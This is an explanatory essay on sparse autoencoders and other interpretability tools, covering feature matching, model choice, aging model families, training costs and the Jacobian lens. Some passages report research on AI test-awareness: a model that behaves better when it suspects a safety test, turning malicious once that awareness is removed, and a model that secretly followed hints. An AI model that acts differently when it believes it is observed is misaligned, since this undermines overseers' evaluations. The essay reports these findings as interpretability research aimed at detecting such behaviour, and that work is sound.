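### Why two SAEs for one model disagree

Comparing two models' features is hard because even two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds share only some of their features. Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary.

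One reason is that a dictionary has a limited number of features. Suppose a model represents four concepts, with one present at each token and each in its own direction of length 1. Two of the concepts appear at 40% of tokens each and two at 10% each. If an SAE has only three features, and we ignore its learned offsets, leaving out a common concept adds 0.4 to the average error, while leaving out a rare one adds 0.1. A well-trained SAE will keep both common concepts, but it does equally well with either rare one, so the random starting point determines which of them gets the third feature.

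Overlapping directions cause a different problem. Suppose an SAE has features for "red circle", "blue square", "red square" and "blue circle", and each direction is the sum of a colour and a shape. For a text about a red circle and a blue square, the activation is

red + circle + blue + square

The SAE can rebuild this exactly with either "red circle" and "blue square" or "red square" and "blue circle". Both descriptions use two features and leave no error, so the training objective doesn't favor the correct one. Barez and colleagues call this an identifiability problem because the data don't determine a single answer. They expect it to be hard to avoid in language models, whose features probably overlap a lot.

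The share of features that match between SAEs trained on different models is hard to interpret without knowing how many match between SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds. Suppose 40% of features match between an SAE trained on Gemma and one trained on Llama. If two Gemma SAEs match on 45%, the models might represent nearly the same things, but if they match on 80%, the models probably differ a lot. Researchers can make that comparison with the extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2, but most public SAEs come from a single seed.

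Another option is to train one dictionary on both models, so there are no separate lists of features to match. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) study this approach for a base model and its fine-tuned version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They try to correct misleading differences between the two models that the sparsity penalty can create.

### One well-studied model or many

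Biologists also do much of their work on a few species. *On model organisms*, a forum post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, explains why a researcher would choose mice over gerbils for an experiment. Mice, cages and trained staff are easy to find. If a mouse produces too much of some protein, another researcher has probably already worked out what that protein does. Each study makes the next one easier, much as published SAEs and feature labels make further work on Gemma easier.

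*On model organisms* calls Gemma, with Gemma Scope, the only clear example in AI safety of a model organism in the older sense, meaning a normally trained model that people study in depth to learn about other models. Models with planted quirks are more like mice bred to develop a disease that may not closely resemble the human one.

Because biologists concentrate on mice, they know far less about other mammals and have to hope that results from mice apply to humans. They have some reason to, since mice and humans share an ancestor and develop in similar ways. Most language models have a weaker connection to each other. They use similar transformer architectures, train on overlapping text, and learn to predict the next token.

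If concentrating on one model is the better strategy, most mechanisms found in Gemma should turn up when researchers look for them in Llama or Qwen. We would also expect researchers to answer the hardest questions first on the model with the most earlier work. If spreading work across models is better, replications should fail often, and in ways that more work on Gemma wouldn't have predicted.

The results so far support each strategy for a different kind of claim. Claims about what a mechanism does, or when it forms, have held up fairly well, though most of the evidence on timing comes from Pythia. Claims about which heads matter, how strongly an intervention works, or which method reads a model best have been much less reliable. A sensible compromise is to explore one model in depth and check the main result on a second family before calling it general. This can take little compute. Dotsinski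 and colleagues needed about 57 hours on one H100 for their final results on three models. A study that relies on SAEs can run the same check if the second family has an SAE suite.

A result that holds for both Gemma and Llama may be true of conventional transformers but not of a mostly recurrent model such as Olmicro. Trott points out that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build most of them for particular research or commercial purposes.

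Automation could make generality matter less, since researchers could run the same search on every new model instead of relying on old results. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of how models resemble each other to interpret what they found. Trott also quotes a 2020 argument by Chris Olah and others that if mechanisms mostly didn't recur across models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models especially important to society and "hope they stop changing every year". In that case, the best model to study would be one that many people use, even if another had better tools.

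## What is lost when a model family ages or its releases stop?

Developers of open-weight models still release new versions every year. Google has replaced Gemma 2 twice since 2024, and Qwen went from version 3 to version 3.6 within 15 months. All four big sparse autoencoder (SAE) suites were made for models that now have successors.

Researchers who have downloaded the Gemma 2 weights and the Gemma Scope SAEs can use them as well now as in 2024, regardless of newer releases. Experiments on open-weight models therefore remain repeatable in principle, whereas closed models can be shut down by their owners. Dong and colleagues found that a third of the papers using closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had used at least one that was shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

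An old model is also a fixed reference, so researchers can compare a new SAE design with older ones on Gemma 2 2B. They need to be sure they have the same files, since a developer can replace the weights published under a name, as EleutherAI did when it retrained Pythia. *jspace lenses*, a collection of tools for Gemma 4 and other models, deals with this by recording the exact revision of the weights used for each tool.

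Older model families also become harder to study as software changes. The next major version of TransformerLens, for example, will drop the class that most older notebooks use. Hosted access lasts only as long as somebody pays for the GPUs. The people who know a model's quirks move on to other models, and results about it gradually become less relevant to the systems people use.

Hosting has held up well so far. Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offers the original suite alongside the new one. Old suites can also improve after release. In November 2025, more than a year after the original suite came out, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced new labels for many of its features, written with the help of newer language models. Neuronpedia also publishes its labels and example texts for download, so they could remain available even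 if the website closed.

Researchers don't seem to abandon aging model families quickly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (August 2026) trains new SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both released in 2024. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2. These are only two examples, and a count of papers per model over time would be better evidence.

### How long a suite covers a current model

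| Model | Released | Suite released | Delay | Next generation | Time the suite covered the newest generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | About 5 weeks | Gemma 3, March 2025 | About 7 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | October 2024 | About 3 months | Llama 4, April 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | About 9 months | Gemma 4, by June 2026 | Less than 6 months |
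| Qwen3 | April 2025 | April 2026 | About a year | Qwen3.5, February 2026 | None |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Qwen3.6, by July 2026 | Less than 3 months |

No suite covered its family's newest generation for much more than seven months, so a paper based on a suite will often describe a model that already has a successor.

Google DeepMind must have started work on Gemma Scope before Gemma 2 came out, since the five weeks between the two releases were too short to train hundreds of SAEs on billions of tokens each and write up the results. Only a developer can start before a model's release, but developers aren't always faster than outsiders. The Qwen team took a year to cover Qwen3, while the Fudan group covered Llama 3.1 8B in three months. Google DeepMind's delay grew to nine months for Gemma 3, perhaps because the second suite was much larger.

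Individuals sometimes fill the gap by training their own SAEs. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, the download page for one of these, mentions an earlier one for Qwen3.5 9B from March 2026, a month before Qwen-Scope was released. Each covers a single layer, and they were trained on 200 million and about 50 million tokens, respectively. That is enough to start exploring one layer, but not to trace a computation through the model.

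### Gemma 4, Llama and Pythia

Google doesn't appear to have released an interpretability suite for Gemma 4. In August 2026 its Gemma Scope page listed suites only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, which announced Gemma Scope 2 to the site's users, had no headline about a successor by 9 November. It's too early to conclude that Google has stopped, because if a Gemma 4 suite takes as long to follow its model as Gemma 3's did, it may not arrive until early 2027.

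Outsiders have made several SAEs for Gemma 4 in the meantime. In June 2026, Chanin released one for the 31B model in *Gemma 4 SAEs*. It has about 131,000 features and reads the residual stream at layer 30 of 60. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-31B* page can browse the features, but the site doesn't run the model, so they can't test a feature on their own text.

Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* covers all 60 layers of the same model, with 43,008 features per layer. Claude and GPT-4o independently labelled 50 features in each layer, for a total of 3,000 out of about 2.6 million, or roughly one in 860. For the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B, *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* offers residual-stream SAEs with 49,152 features, which its maker publishes layer by layer as they finish training.

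These releases for Gemma 4 supply only SAEs. Researchers can use them to start looking for features, but still need transcoders to trace circuits. The releases also lack Gemma Scope 2's choice of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, which lets users check whether a result depends on one particular SAE.

Llama is in a different position because its main tools came from Fudan University, Goodfire and individuals, not Meta, and these developers don't need a new Llama to continue. Neuronpedia began running Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE in November 2025, "by popular demand", almost a year after the model came out. At the same time, it added Andy Arditi's SAEs for seven layers of the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B.

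Research on Llama has stayed with the 3.1 and 3.3 generation. Most of these researchers would find Llama 4 hard to adopt because even its smallest model has 109 billion total parameters, and there is no newer 8B Llama to move their experiments to. For them, Llama releases have effectively stopped, even though the tools for the family keep improving.

Pythia has had no new generation since 2023. PolyPythias added more training runs in 2025, but with the same design and training text. Dong and colleagues nevertheless list Pythia and Llama 3.2 among the most used model families at about a billion parameters. In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* still used published Pythia SAEs unchanged.

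Pythia has lost less of its usefulness with age than one might expect because researchers mostly use it to study how a model acquires basic abilities, which doesn't require a model that people would choose as a chatbot today. Age matters more to Gemma Scope users who study refusals or deception, because they want to learn about systems in use.

### What older models can't show

Many behaviours that worry safety researchers appear only in long texts. An AI agent may read files, run commands and reason about the results for tens of thousands of tokens before it does anything wrong. Gemma 2 can process only 8,192 tokens at once, and Pythia only 2,048, so neither could take in the full record of such a task.

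Llama 3.1 8B accepts texts much longer than those used to train its SAEs, which have had little testing at such lengths. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested them on passages of 8,192. In the last 1,024 tokens of the longer passages, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data. That increase is small, but 8,192 tokens is still short for an agent's work.

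Researchers can't run some experiments on older models such as Gemma 2, which doesn't produce a separate chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes one such experiment. The company trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that reasons in many steps and uses tools. It then strengthened or weakened features while the model was reasoning about a coding task, which changed the model's chain of thought.

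A newer model doesn't have to be that large. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (January 2026) studies step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. It came out before Qwen-Scope, so the researchers trained their own SAEs.

Awareness of being tested is harder to study on open-weight models. The best example comes from Claude, whose weights Anthropic doesn't publish. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers read words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model's activations during safety tests, even when its answers didn't mention them. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it otherwise hadn't.

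If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. But the evidence from removing the representations isn't conclusive. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, points out that the intervention may work partly by stopping the model from writing certain words, which then changes the rest of its answer.

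Suspicion of being tested is probably rarer in older, weaker models and probably affects their behaviour less, so researchers have less of it to study. Base models are also a poor substitute for post-trained ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that after post-training, reactions such as safety concerns appear in a model's activations while it is still processing the user's message. Pythia has no post-trained models in which researchers could look for these reactions.

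### What it costs to move to a new model

Published compute figures for training one SAE differ widely, even on the same model. For Qwen3 1.7B, *SAEPO* (2026) reports 8.1 GPU-hours and *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116. The second SAE has a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 64 times the width of the model's activations, and its training used 80 gigabytes of text.

The time needed to train an SAE depends heavily on the amount of text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 3 hours on one H100 for 300 million tokens and about 12 hours for 1.5 billion, which is nearly proportional, at 100 to 125 million tokens an hour.

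These figures allow a rough estimate for a whole suite. Suppose the new model is like Gemma 2 9B, with 42 layers, and researchers want one SAE for the residual stream, attention and MLP at each layer. This requires 126 SAEs. The times in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* work out at 4 GPU-hours for each SAE on Gemma 2 9B, with about 500 million tokens. The right-hand column below uses 4 billion tokens, the least that Lieberum and colleagues used, and the storage figures scale down from theirs. Assuming that cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens, and that a GPU rents for $2 an hour:

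| | 500 million tokens per SAE | 4 billion tokens per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 4 GPU-hours | 32 GPU-hours |
| Residual stream only, 42 SAEs | 168 GPU-hours | 1,344 GPU-hours |
| All three sites, 126 SAEs | 504 GPU-hours | 4,032 GPU-hours |
| Time for all 126 on eight GPUs | Under 3 days | 3 weeks |
| Rent for all 126 | About $1,000 | About $8,000 |
| Storage for one site's activations | About 6 tebibytes | About 50 tebibytes |
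| Storage for all 126 sites at once | About 800 tebibytes | About 6 pebibytes |

The actual total would be higher, because the estimate covers only one dictionary size and one sparsity level, whereas Gemma Scope has about five sparsity levels for each combination of site and size. The estimate also leaves out failed runs, and the total would rise further if each SAE required its own pass through the model. Even so, a university group could train a basic suite for a 9B model, at least in terms of GPU time.

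Researchers can avoid most of the activation storage involved in training SAEs. For Llama Scope, Zhengfu He and colleagues alternated between running the model and training the SAEs, keeping only a temporary buffer of activations. This let them train SAEs for an 8B model on a single A100. However, they had to regenerate the activations for each additional dictionary size.

Evaluating the SAEs can take as much compute as training them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* trained 162 SAEs on about 74 million tokens each. Each typically took half an hour to two hours on workstation GPUs, or roughly 80 to 320 GPU-hours in total. Evaluating more than 600 SAEs, including these, took another 150 to 200 GPU-hours, mostly to have language models explain the features. Labelling a whole suite would be a larger job, because the 126 SAEs in the estimate have 16,384 features each, or about 2 million in total.

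Even researchers at a large company make compromises when training SAEs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), who worked mainly at Alibaba, had 14 H20 data-centre GPUs for *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs for the instruct versions of three Qwen3 models, using 5 to 9 billion tokens. They covered three sites in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream in the first nine of the 8B model's 36 layers. They describe training a comprehensive suite as "still highly resource-intensive".

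*DLM-Scope* (2026) is a smaller effort, with 36 SAEs for Llama 3 8B that cover six layers at six sparsity levels. Each SAE was trained on 150 million tokens and takes up about 512 megabytes. The work needed one H100. A set like this may be enough for a study of only a few layers.

Training an SAE takes far more storage and compute for the largest models. For its SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer, which filled about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours, before SAE training could begin. Goodfire used software it had modified for speed, and estimated that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken almost a week.

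### What makes moving cheaper

Open training code saves researchers much of the work of designing an SAE. The chain-of-thought study of Qwen3 used the public library sparsify with its default settings and no model-specific tuning. *Your LLM, Your Style* also followed a public recipe, and trained each SAE on one GPU. Supporting a new architecture also takes less work now that AI models help write library adapters.

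Starting from an existing SAE can also help, as model stitching did within the Pythia family. Nobody seems to have tested whether stitching works between generations, such as from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

Some questions can be answered with a linear probe instead of an SAE, and training a probe takes seconds once the activations are available. The labelled examples can be reused with a new model because they are just texts. A team with 4,000 labelled prompts for detecting harmful requests can run them through Gemma 4 and have a new probe the same day. But a probe detects only what its makers thought to label, so researchers who don't know what they're looking for need a more open-ended tool.

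### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is more open-ended and still takes little work for each new model. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. The older logit lens is similar, but it treats the middle layers as if they used the same directions for concepts as the last layer, which often isn't true.

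Gurnee and colleagues correct for the difference. They measure how a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ and token t would change the model's final-layer vector at that token and every later one. A Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. They average it over tokens and prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they then calculate

word probabilities = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

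where W_U is the model's final weight matrix, norm is its last normalisation step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J(ℓ) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the direction that makes the model write "spider". The logit lens looks up (1, 0) and returns whatever word the last layer associates with that direction. The Jacobian lens first turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and returns "spider". It averages over many prompts because a single prompt would mix up what the concept generally does with how the model uses it in that prompt.

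When someone asks a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* ranks "spiders" first, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

Like an SAE, the lens is tied to one set of weights, but a new one is much easier to fit. For activations with 4,096 entries, the lens has 16.8 million numbers per layer, a sixteenth as many as a Llama Scope SAE with 32,768 features. It outputs words, so nobody has to label anything. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, but according to *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's guide to the code, about 100 are enough for a usable lens. At 128 tokens each, 1,000 prompts contain 128,000 tokens, compared with 500 million for an SAE trained with fairly little compute. The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens, because each prompt requires many backward passes through the model.

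According to *jspace-lenses*, a user fitted a lens to a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model overnight on a laptop. For the review that Anthropic requested, researchers fitted one to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. They also tried a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. A coding agent that had read the paper did the replication "pretty well", though the reviewer recommends checking such work carefully.

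Ready-made lenses have spread much faster than SAE suites. In the week of the paper's release, Neuronpedia offered them for 36 models, the largest a Llama with 70 billion parameters. The files can be downloaded from the *jacobian lens* repository under the MIT licence. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* covers a model with about 950 billion parameters. The *jspace lenses* collection includes a lens for Gemma 4 12B, the model for which joggyback wanted an SAE.

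A lens can't replace every tool in a suite. It can find only concepts that match a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues found its output noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It also doesn't show how the model computed a concept, which is what transcoders are for. The reviewer expects SAEs to find more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones, and recommends using the lens more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them.

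Early tests support that caution. One user, commenting on the review, reports testing Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5 7B on a model that secretly followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, and a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the user had set in advance for calling the lens better.

Lens results also depend on the model's vocabulary. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer's team found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" at ambiguous sentences, such as the first line of a poem that initially looks like prose. Qwen has a single token for that phrase. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same idea, but the lens would have no single token for it, so a failed replication on Gemma or Llama wouldn't show that the idea was missing.

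Results on old models can mislead researchers about new methods. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. More data and several other changes didn't help. GPT-2 may do too little reasoning between input and output for the lens to detect, or the test may have favoured the logit lens. Either way, a researcher who tried new methods only on GPT-2 would probably have abandoned the Jacobian lens.
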